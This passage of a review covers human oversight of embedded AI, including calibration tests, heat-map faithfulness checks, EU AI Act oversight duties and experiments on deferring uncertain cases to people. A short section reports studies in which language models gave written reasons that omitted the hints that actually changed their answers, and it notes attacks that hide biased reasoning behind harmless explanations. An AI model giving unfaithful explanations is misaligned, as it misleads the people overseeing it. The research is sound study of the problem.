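Small changes to the question can make an answer impossible to check. A drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect that showing the path to one would help little, but that showing the shortest path to each would help. Predictions are even harder to check, because nothing on a display can confirm today that a machine will break down next month. A household robot's report of an obstacle is easier to check, because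 the owner can look at the photograph of the obstacle or at the obstacle itself.

The override example shows that verification is not strictly necessary. An odd-looking explanation there does not prove the AI wrong, since the AI is still right in most of those cases, yet the explanation raises accuracy to 92.2%. Fok and Weld allow for this, because they treat verifiability as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation sometimes reveals a fatal flaw, though they think this is rare. Their evidence is a table of past experiments. Explanations clearly succeeded in only five of these, and all five let people check the answer. But Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were known, so the table is not an independent test of their thesis.

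### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI where it is right and override it where it is wrong. Fok and Weld object that this definition can make appropriateness depend on luck. Suppose two people with identical files apply for loans, the AI makes the same prediction about both, and only one repays. By the usual definition, a banker should have followed the AI in one case and not in the other. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether people follow the AI or their own judgment, whichever is more likely to be right given what they know at the time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found three competing views of appropriate reliance in 22 experiments.

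Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance level as how often that person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and draws the right conclusions from it. People may fall short of this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

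For example, suppose a robot and its owner disagree about whether there is a cable in each of 100 photographs, and the robot is right about 60. Its explanation looks odd in 40 cases, and the robot is right in only 10 of those. An ideal owner would override the robot in those 40 cases, getting 30 right, and follow it in the other 60, getting 50 right, for a total of 80.

An owner who always follows the robot gets 60 right and loses 20 through overreliance. A second owner follows the robot in 60 cases picked at random and gets only 52 right on average. This owner's reliance level is perfect, so the whole loss of 28 is discrimination loss. A manufacturer who recorded only how often owners followed the robot would conclude that the second owner was using it ideally, even though that owner would have got more right by always following it.

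It is not obvious which remedy reduces which loss. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, they found that people who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap explanation, and about the same reliance loss. The accuracy figure seems to have helped people tell when the AI was the better judge, even though it was the same for every review and might be expected to change only how often they followed the AI. In another experiment, with law-school admission questions, people followed the AI too often, but most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

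Their framework also implies a limit on what an explanation can add. An explanation drawn entirely from the case and the AI's answer gives no new information to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such an explanation can therefore help only because real people overlook things or lack the time to work them out. A device can do more if it shows a reading from a sensor the user can't access, but then it is supplying evidence as well as explaining its answer.

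### Five conditions for acting correctly

These arguments imply five conditions that a display and its user have to meet:

1. The display is accurate. A confidence figure has to be calibrated, and a stated reason has to be true. Where the user can check the answer directly, it matters less whether the explanation is faithful to the model.
2. The display separates right outputs from wrong ones. An accurate description of the model's reasoning fails this condition if it looks equally plausible in both cases.
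3. Checking costs less than doing the task. In the override example, the user has to look at 1,000 explanations to gain 22 correct answers. At ten seconds each, that takes almost three hours, before the user has decided any of the 140 odd-looking cases.
4. The user has the skill, time and attention to check. Someone who does not know what a valid path is cannot verify one, and a driver may have only seconds to try.
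5. The user can change the outcome. A correct judgement is useless if the device ignores it or has already acted.

The third condition favours deferral over displays that the user has to monitor. In the earlier deferral example, the device prevented 40 errors by asking 100 questions, and its user could ignore the other 900 cases.

The fifth need is easy to overlook, because designers may assume that information leads to action. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imagined AI tools for their work. The participants named 60 kinds of action, some of which, such as phoning a pharmacist or speaking to another teacher, need more than a screen. But when one doctor considered what to do with information about the variables a model had used, the doctor's answer was to trust the application more. That would improve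 the result only if the application deserved more trust.

How demanding the conditions are depends on the user's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks taking over from a failing AI as the least demanding form of oversight, followed by detecting its errors, and then by working with the AI to outperform both the AI and the person alone. A user whom the device prompts for help doesn't have to notice that something is wrong, but still needs enough information to take over. A user who has to detect errors depends much more on the second condition.

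### Effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a similar list for people who supervise an AI. They argue that to reduce the AI's risks, a supervisor needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference, which a broken stop button does not provide. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when. Self-control includes staying attentive, which may be impossible for someone watching a fleet of self-driving cars that rarely need help.

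None of the five conditions covers fitting intentions. A user may see that the device is wrong and be able to correct it, but not want to. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may accept a doubtful output if they fear they could not justify overriding it. This problem seems more relevant to hospitals than to homes, where owners usually want their robots to work.

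Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for preventing the harm. If they are right, a manufacturer cannot pass responsibility to users merely by giving them a screen and a button, because a user who had no way to recognise the error is not responsible for missing it.

Attention is particularly hard to secure because users of a reliable device have good reason to focus on something else. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may grow careless after a long period without errors. They suggest letting people form their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. This would probably make their judgement more independent, but it conflicts with the third condition, because the user then does the task every time.

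### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes some of these conditions mandatory. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, and it mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools" (reprinted in part in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, 2025). According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking), interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

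| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The display is accurate | Epistemic access | Correct interpretation of the output |
| It separates right from wrong outputs | Epistemic access | Knowledge of the system's limits, in part |
| Checking costs less than doing the task | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
| The user has skill, time and attention | Epistemic access and self-control | Competent staff who are alert to automation bias |
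| The user can change the outcome | Causal power | Power to override and stop |
| The user wants to prevent harm | Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent |

The Act does not clearly favor either transparency or reliabilism. An overseer could learn a system's capacities and limits from test results, but may need some insight into the reasons for a particular output to interpret it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that the Act's wording treats "understanding" a neural network like understanding a colleague. The criticism is fair, but a regulator could avoid much of the problem by testing whether overseers catch errors instead of asking whether they understand the network.

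Asking the user for help does not by itself make a device comply with Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that oversight under the article is corrective, meaning that the overseer monitors the system from outside and intervenes when necessary. A user who answers the device's questions is helping to make the decision. On this reading, Schöning and Westerkamp's interface would also have to let the user override high-confidence outputs that the device never asked about.

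The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit and critical infrastructure. For most embedded AI, the relevant date is 2 August 2028, when the duties will start to apply to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself such a product. Legal 500 gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to specify how manufacturers can comply.

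These duties may never apply to older devices. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply will fall under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though the rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities. A manufacturer could therefore sell a medical device in early 2028 and leave its interface as it is, provided that it does not significantly change the design and the device is not intended for public authorities.

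## Tests of whether a device's confidence and explanations are accurate

Before any user sees a device, engineers can test whether its display is accurate and whether the display looks different when the device is wrong. They need only cases with known answers.

### How engineers measure calibration

The usual measure of how far an AI falls short of perfect calibration is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. Suppose a robot vacuum classifies 1,000 objects:

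| Average confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 630 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 0 points |
| 55% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.5 points. This figure doesn't show that the vacuum is overconfident about 700 objects and underconfident about 100. Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) point out in *QUTE* that the result also depends on how many bins the testers choose, and that a few crowded bins determine most of it because networks tend to give high confidence to nearly everything.

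A device that has to choose which cases to hand over needs more than a low calibration error. The vacuum in the example is right 84.5% of the time. If it gave every object a confidence of 84.5%, its calibration error would be zero, but it could not pick out the doubtful cases. Testers therefore also measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 50% if confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, and 100% if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. It matters more than calibration error to a manufacturer who wants the device to ask its user, because moving the threshold can make up for confidence that is too high on every answer, but no threshold helps if right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

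### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A typical classifier computes a score for each class it was trained on and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. It has no class for anything else. A network trained only on handwritten digits must divide 100% among the ten digits even if the picture shows a shirt, and nothing in its training prevents one digit from getting almost all of it.

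In Ghanathe and Wilton's test of this case, a correctly classified digit had a higher confidence than a picture of clothing only 7% of the time. A device that asked the user about its least confident answers would therefore have asked about the digits and accepted its answers for the clothing. Averaging the outputs of two networks raised the figure to 78%. The 7% result is extreme enough that someone should repeat the test.

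A device's confidence can also be inaccurate for familiar objects when fog, blur or noise degrades the picture. Ghanathe and Wilton compared four sizes of an image-recognition network. The largest classified 89% of clean pictures correctly, with a calibration error of 6 percentage points. On corrupted pictures, its accuracy fell to 25% and its calibration error rose to 43 points. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the corrupted pictures was about 68%.

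The three smaller networks had calibration errors of 25 to 28 points on the corrupted pictures. This somewhat supports Schöning and Westerkamp's preference for small networks. However, the small networks were about as inaccurate on those pictures as the largest one, and the smallest was right on only 72% of the clean pictures.

Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence and takes little computation. It divides all of a network's scores by one constant before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose the constant on ordinary data, so it may not suit other data. When Ghanathe and Wilton tested a temperature-scaled network with several outputs on foggy images of digits, its median confidence was still 99%. Their proposed alternative lowered it to 51%.

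### Better confidence on a small chip

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose outputs the device averages. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so averaging lowers the confidence on unfamiliar inputs, as it should. But the device has to store every network and run them one after another. An early-exit ensemble saves some of this work by using a single network with extra outputs, called exits, partway through. The exits need additional layers to be accurate, and these take up memory.

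In Ghanathe and Wilton's method, several small outputs at the end of the network repeatedly copy settings from the early exits during training, which makes these outputs differ from one another. The developers remove the early exits before installing the network, and the device averages only the outputs at the end. The table gives results for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, on one board with 2 megabytes of storage and one with 256 kilobytes.

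| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error on clean pictures | Larger board | Smaller board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83% | 4.9 points | 344 KB, 58 ms | 188 KB, 291 ms |
| Ensemble of two networks | 88% | 1.5 points | 423 KB, 116 ms | Does not fit |
| Early-exit ensemble | 85% | 3.3 points | 736 KB, 65 ms | Does not fit |
| Ghanathe and Wilton's method | 85% | 2.5 points | 355 KB, 60 ms | 201 KB, 298 ms |

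On the smaller board, their method halves the calibration error but uses 7% more storage and takes 2% longer. The ensemble of two networks exceeded the limit by only 1.9 kilobytes, so a little trimming might make it fit, but it would still take about twice as long as a single network.

The improvement is less useful to a device that has to decide when to ask. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose only from 84% to 86% on a mix of clean and corrupted photographs. On handwritten digits, it rose from 75% to 87%. A manufacturer who looked only at the calibration error would overestimate how much better the device had become at deciding when to ask.

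In *SNAP-UQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) report even better results with small add-ons that predict a layer's values from the layer before. A large prediction error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Their figures need care, because the photograph network ran faster on a small microcontroller with the add-ons (178 milliseconds) than without them (260), and extra computation cannot by itself speed up a network. They mention code optimisations in the version with the add-ons, which may explain the difference. Their AUROC scores for seven rival methods also match those published by Ghanathe and Wilton to the last digit, so these may not be new measurements.

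Bayesian networks need more energy, memory and computation. They replace each fixed parameter with a range of possible values, draw from these ranges several times and measure how much the answers vary. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026), which describes a chip for search-and-rescue drones, reports that the extra operations multiply the energy for each pass by about six. It says few commercial edge devices use such networks because of the memory and computation they require.

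Conformal prediction, which the KnowNo robots used to decide when to ask, puts little load on the chip because developers work out the cut-off in advance and the device only has to store it. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) describes the technique for small models that can call on a larger one, and *TCUQ* (2025) proposes a version for microcontrollers that calibrates on a stream of data. Developers can instead build the set of likely answers directly from the model's probabilities, but *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) explains that an overconfident model then produces sets that are too small and an underconfident one produces sets that are too large. A device that asks whenever more than one answer remains would therefore ask too rarely if its model is overconfident and too often if it is underconfident.

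### Using confidence to save energy

A device can also use its confidence to decide when to stop computing. In *Adaptive AI*, Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026) added three early exits to MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network for small devices, and ran it on a chip that draws less than 100 milliwatts. At each exit, the network stops if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise continues. They tested it on 5,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object.

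| Confidence needed to stop | Accuracy | Average delay | Energy per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops early | 80.3% | 49.3 ms | 2.1 mJ |
| 90% | 80.7% | 38.6 ms | 1.7 mJ |
| 70% | 79.5% | 35.0 ms | 1.6 mJ |
| 50% | 76.1% | 31.7 ms | 1.4 mJ |

The exits added only 0.1 megabytes to a 2.5-megabyte network. At the 70% threshold, 27% of the pictures left at the first two exits, which would be only 35% and 55% accurate if used on every picture. Since overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, the confident answers at these exits must mostly have been right. But Crupi and colleagues did not measure calibration or test corrupted or unfamiliar pictures.

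If the network's confidence is still below the threshold at the last exit, it answers anyway. A device with an interface could then ask its user without further computation by the network, though sending the question would use energy. Crupi and colleagues estimate that a battery-powered camera needs 2 millijoules to transmit two bytes by long-range radio, compared with 1.7 millijoules to classify the picture. Including the picture in the question would take far more energy.

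A device that notices a general problem with its inputs, such as a foggy lens, can alert the user instead of asking many separate questions, and wiping the lens is easier than classifying a hundred foggy pictures. Ghanathe and Wilton had their networks track average confidence over the last 100 answers and raise an alarm when it dropped. On a scale where 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.78 for the most severe corruption of the photographs but only 0.30 for the mildest.

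### How a heat map is made

A heat map colours the regions of a picture that contributed most to the network's answer. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the score for that answer would change if the pixels or the network's internal values changed slightly. This takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. The backward pass is difficult on a small chip because the chip has to store intermediate results that it could otherwise discard.

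Class activation mapping (CAM) does not need the backward pass in networks with a suitable structure. The last image-processing layer produces a coarse grid of values for each feature it detects. CAM adds these grids, weighting each by how much its feature contributes to the answer.

Other methods, such as LIME and RISE, need no access to the network's internal values. They hide different parts of the picture, run the network again each time and estimate from the scores which parts mattered. They work with almost any network, but they are slow. A heat map that needed 1,000 runs of the single network would take almost five minutes on Ghanathe and Wilton's smaller board.

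### Deleting and restoring the highlighted regions

To test whether a heat map is faithful, testers change the regions it highlights. In a deletion test, they blur the picture a little at a time, starting with the most strongly highlighted regions, and record the network's score for its original answer. If these regions drove the answer, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the highlighted regions first, and the score should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

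However, networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs such as partly blurred pictures. The score might fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the network has lost the evidence it relied on. Testers can allow for this by also blurring regions in an arbitrary order and checking how much faster the score falls when they use the heat map's order.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a different test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A heat map that depends on that learning should then change completely, but the maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, which looks convincing to people whatever the network is doing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based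 relative of CAM, passed the test.

Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can easily score well on this kind of check, so passing it does not prove that a method is good. A map of random noise, for example, scores well because it changes completely whenever anything changes.

### Can heat maps expose a bad reason?

The best-known successes of heat maps are cases where a network was right for a bad reason. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes two. One network recognised horses by a copyright tag that often appeared in horse photographs, and another told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Both cues were visible, and a person who saw them highlighted could tell that they were irrelevant.

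Adebayo and colleagues tested a harder case in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on artificial cues planted in the data, then tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who did not know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight background blur. Some heat maps also suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

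This is a serious problem for device displays, because users rarely know in advance which bad reason to look for. Someone can also manipulate an explanation. Biecek and Samek describe an attack on a network that explains its answers by showing similar examples. After subtle changes to a picture of a bird, the network explained its answer with pictures of cars. A user would notice that, but Biecek and Samek also cite a survey of ways to hide biased reasoning behind harmless-looking explanations.

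### Heat maps of skin lesions

In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) compared 67 versions of heat map for MobileNetV3-Small, a network small enough to be a candidate for a microcontroller. They trained the network to sort pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses and tested the heat maps on 2,004 pictures. Nearly all the versions were variants of CAM, which has a 7 × 7 grid in this network. Some variants made the grid coarser, and others kept only the strongest cells.

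The fidelity test divided each picture into 196 squares and blurred or restored them in 20 steps. The stability test shifted each picture by up to six pixels, added slight noise and measured how similar the new heat map was to the old one.

| Heat map | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Only cells above a 60% threshold, in one colour | 0.73 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Only the strongest cell | 0.45 | 0.94 |
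| One cell covering the whole picture | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The last heat map is perfectly stable but useless, because it is the same for every picture. A manufacturer who chose the most stable explanation would therefore choose a display that gives the user no information.

The fidelity scores are relative to the 67 versions, so 0.94 means that plain CAM was among the best of them, not that it was 94% faithful. The useless map is a rough baseline because following it means blurring the squares in an arbitrary order. This lowered the network's score by 0.93 on average, compared with 1.33 for plain CAM. About 70% of plain CAM's drop therefore came from blurring the picture, whatever the order. CAM finds regions that matter, but its advantage is smaller than the fidelity scores of 0.94 and 0.05 suggest.

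Plain CAM also had the lowest estimated resource use. It needed about 28 kilobytes of working memory, and Dehghani and colleagues assumed that 184 kilobytes would be free. A 5 × 5 grid needed 9 kilobytes but took slightly longer to produce, because shrinking the grid is an extra step. These are estimates for a generic chip, and the timings came from the computer they used for the experiment. They did not run the network on a physical microcontroller, show the heat maps to dermatologists, or compare the maps with outlines of the lesions.

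The network diagnosed only 66.8% of the test pictures correctly. A program that always answered "mole" would do about as well, because ordinary moles make up 6,705 of the 10,015 pictures in the data set. Such a program would miss every rarer diagnosis, though, and the network's training gave those extra weight. The fidelity test uses the network's answer whether or not it is correct, so about a third of the heat maps explained a wrong diagnosis, and these could score just as well as the others. Dehghani and colleagues did not report whether the maps for wrong diagnoses looked different, which matters more than fidelity to a user who has to decide when to override the device. They could have checked this without recruiting anyone.

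### Written reasons from language models

A device that can run or reach a language model could explain its answers in words, which are easier to read than a heat map but may be no more faithful. Researchers test whether these explanations are faithful by adding something to a question that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct option was always "A". The models picked "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and justified it without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint in the question had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and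 DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation is not evidence of what produced the answer. The test also detects only the influences that researchers plant.

### Accurate displays and better decisions

A display could pass all of these tests without helping anyone. If a better method changes a confidence figure from 88% to 85%, the user may still make the same decision. A dermatologist who has already examined a mole closely may learn nothing from a faithful heat map of it. Only experiments with people can measure whether the display improves their decisions, because that depends on what they would have done without it.

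## Experiments on handing uncertain cases to people

When researchers simulate deferral, they often take the person's answers from old records, as Mozannar and Sontag did. This assumes that people answer the same way whether or not an AI hands them the case. But a user who is asked for help can infer that the case is hard, and one who also sees the AI's guess may adopt it. If either changes the answers, a manufacturer that relies on old records will misjudge how much its users can help.

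### The wildlife-camera experiment

Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with their wildlife AI, which defers to a person when its score falls between two cut-offs. They chose the cut-offs by giving equal weight to photographs with and without animals and penalising deferral.

The AI deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test photographs. It was right on 57.7% of these and 97.8% of the rest, so the cut-offs picked out hard cases. Bondi and colleagues estimate that a person would need at most 3 hours a month to check the deferred photographs, compared with 302 hours to check all photographs. The 302-hour figure implies ten seconds per photograph, but they estimate one second for easy ones. At one second each, checking everything would take a little over 30 hours a month, so deferral would still save about 90% of the time.

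Bondi and colleagues then showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people they had recruited online. They chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages, which mentioned the deferral, the AI's prediction, both or neither. The table shows how often participants were right. The figures for the messages with a prediction are approximate because they are calculated from averages across several messages.

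| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral while hiding the prediction worked best, raising accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over showing neither. The assumption behind simulated deferral therefore did not hold in this experiment. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but they did not measure how long people looked at the photographs.

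Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions misled them more than correct ones helped. When the message did not mention the deferral, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so there were few wrong answers left to fix. On the photographs it got wrong, they were close to guessing, so they were easier to sway.

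The even split between right and wrong predictions exaggerates this harm. If the two effects stayed the same size, they would cancel out when the AI was right on 63% of the deferred cases. At the AI's actual rate of 57.7%, showing the prediction would lower accuracy by less than one point. Showing a device's answer might therefore do little harm, or even help, if the device hands over many cases it would have got right.

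The benefit of asking people was also small. When participants did not see the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI had got right and 50.5% of the ones it had got wrong. For the mix of right and wrong predictions among the deferred photographs, that works out to about 60% accuracy, barely above the AI's own 57.7%. Since the AI deferred only 1% of photographs, asking these participants would raise overall accuracy by a few hundredths of a percentage point, and asking someone who never made a mistake would raise it by about 0.4 points. But the participants were beginners who had practised on ten photographs, so experienced volunteers might do better. Two experts who took the same survey were also more accurate when they knew about the deferral.

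A visible prediction may also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested a worst case, using only questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost never said "I don't know", whether they had requested the advice or it appeared automatically. They answered more questions than people without AI but were right only about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising errors helped only partly. A device that asks its user for help is safer if the user can say "I don't know", because the device can then stop or fall back on a default instead of acting on a guess.

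### Choosing cases that suit people

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found no clear benefit from telling people that an AI had passed a case on to them. They asked 196 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as bears and boats. Among participants who received photographs the AI had passed on, those who knew this were right 84.5% of the time, and those who didn't were right 83.7% of the time. Neither group saw the AI's prediction. Each group had only about 65 people, and their scores varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3.5 points.

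The choice of cases made a much larger difference. Their AI had learned from people's past labels when to defer, so it handed over the photographs on which it predicted people would do better. The AI would have been right on only 60% of these photographs. Together, the AI and the participants were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone and 67.1% for people alone. These figures imply that the AI handed over about 17% of the photographs. The wildlife AI's decisions to defer were based only on its own score, and the people it would have deferred to were hardly more accurate than it was.

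Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation improves people's performance, partly by making them more confident in their own ability. Their experiment cannot show this, because the people who worked alone saw randomly chosen photographs rather than the ones the AI had handed over. If the AI handed over photographs that suit people, that alone would raise their accuracy and confidence. The team's result does not depend on this explanation.

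Who decides when to hand over a case also seems to matter. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes three more experiments on classifying images. Results were best when the AI handed over the images it was uncertain about. When people chose which images to give to the AI, the two together did no better than the AI alone, because people misjudged which images were hard. This supports Schöning and Westerkamp's decision to let the device start the exchange.

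### Clinicians and withheld predictions

In these experiments, each case involved a single question, but a medical device may have to answer several questions about the same patient and be unsure about only one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with 259 clinicians from nine American states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

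The clinicians had to treat acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. It has three common causes, which can occur in any combination. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids, so each patient requires three treatment decisions. Jabbour and colleagues wrote 45 cases based on real patients and gave each clinician nine of them.

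All the clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw the AI's predictions for all three causes. The other 134 saw only some of the predictions, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. Before they started, these clinicians had to confirm that this message did not mean the AI thought the patient was free of the condition.

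The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was marked as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing mostly wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them recovered 5 of these points, and the remaining 7-point gap was not statistically significant. But clinicians who read that the AI was deferring missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant difference. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in this illness, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

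Jabbour and colleagues suggest that, despite the check, clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The predictions still on the screen may also have made the other causes come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. This suggests that training might help, although the study did not test the difference for significance, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often physicians.

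Everyone did the unaided cases first, which weakens the comparison with unaided work. Tiredness or haste could have contributed to the missed treatments, which rose about equally in both groups. The comparison between showing and withholding predictions avoids this problem because it is randomised. It suggests that withholding predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. However, the main analysis compared each group only with unaided work, so it did not test whether the improvement from 50% to 55% could be due to chance.

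A real device would probably do worse, because nobody would know in advance which of its predictions were wrong. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. According to their main text, they withheld every wrong prediction and added enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total. Their appendix says instead that they withheld most of the wrong predictions, and that 91% of the predictions they showed were correct. In the wildlife experiment, where predictions were withheld based only on the AI's own score, 57.7% of the withheld predictions were correct. A medical device that worked this way would withhold many more correct predictions and still show some wrong ones made with high confidence.

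Even with this advantage, clinicians were less accurate on these decisions than they were without the AI. Designers can't assume that clinicians will decide as well when the AI withholds an answer as they would without the AI, especially when its other answers remain on the screen. A message such as "not assessed, please check for heart failure" might reduce missed treatments, but this would need testing.

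### Repeated requests

A user who answers many requests in a row may start to notice patterns in them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first showed in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral can produce very uneven sets of cases. They trained AIs on chest X-rays, only 3.21% of which belonged to the rarer class. When the AIs handed over 10% of all cases, these included 38% to 48% of the rare ones, depending on the method.

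They then tested how such uneven sets affect people. Each of 226 participants sorted 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones, without learning whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of both, another saw 90% smooth galaxies, and the third saw 90% non-smooth ones. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies recognised 62% of them, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% in the mostly non-smooth group. Both uneven groups did worse on the class they saw most often, and their raw accuracy was 65% to 66%, compared with 75% in the balanced group.

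This is the opposite of what happens in some searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage, where people tend to miss the rare item. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong, which fits this explanation, but the analysis was exploratory. If this explanation is right, the owner of a robot vacuum that asks mainly about real cables may eventually decide that they cannot all be cables. Telling users to expect an uneven mix might help, though Pesenti and colleagues did not try this.

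Accuracy did not decline over the 150 photographs, so tiredness does not seem to have been a problem. But the study was short, and participants with the best scores received a bonus. A user whose device interrupts them several times a day for a year has less reason to concentrate.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when an adviser sometimes gives no advice. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and could revise each one after hearing from an AI. For roughly half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two decisions in the middle. For the others, it gave sound advice every time. The researchers then measured how often people followed the AI on the last two decisions.

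Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% followed the advice if the AI had sometimes withheld it and 38.2% if the AI had always given advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap among the self-rated experts arose because those who received advice every time gradually stopped following it, even though it was never wrong, and not because occasional silence made the others keener on advice.

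Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point increase among experts. Irritation might explain some of the rest, because where the AI was silent for one group, it recommended the alternative to the other group, even to people who had already made an equally good choice. The researchers' checks found no sign that disagreement with the AI caused the decline, but the experiment still compares silence with advice that was often pointless.

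The participants made every decision themselves and never had to answer a question from the AI, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how often a device should ask. It suggests that unnecessary messages can make confident users less willing to follow useful ones. This supports Schöning and Westerkamp's plan to keep the interface minimal and gives manufacturers a reason to count unnecessary questions as well as errors.

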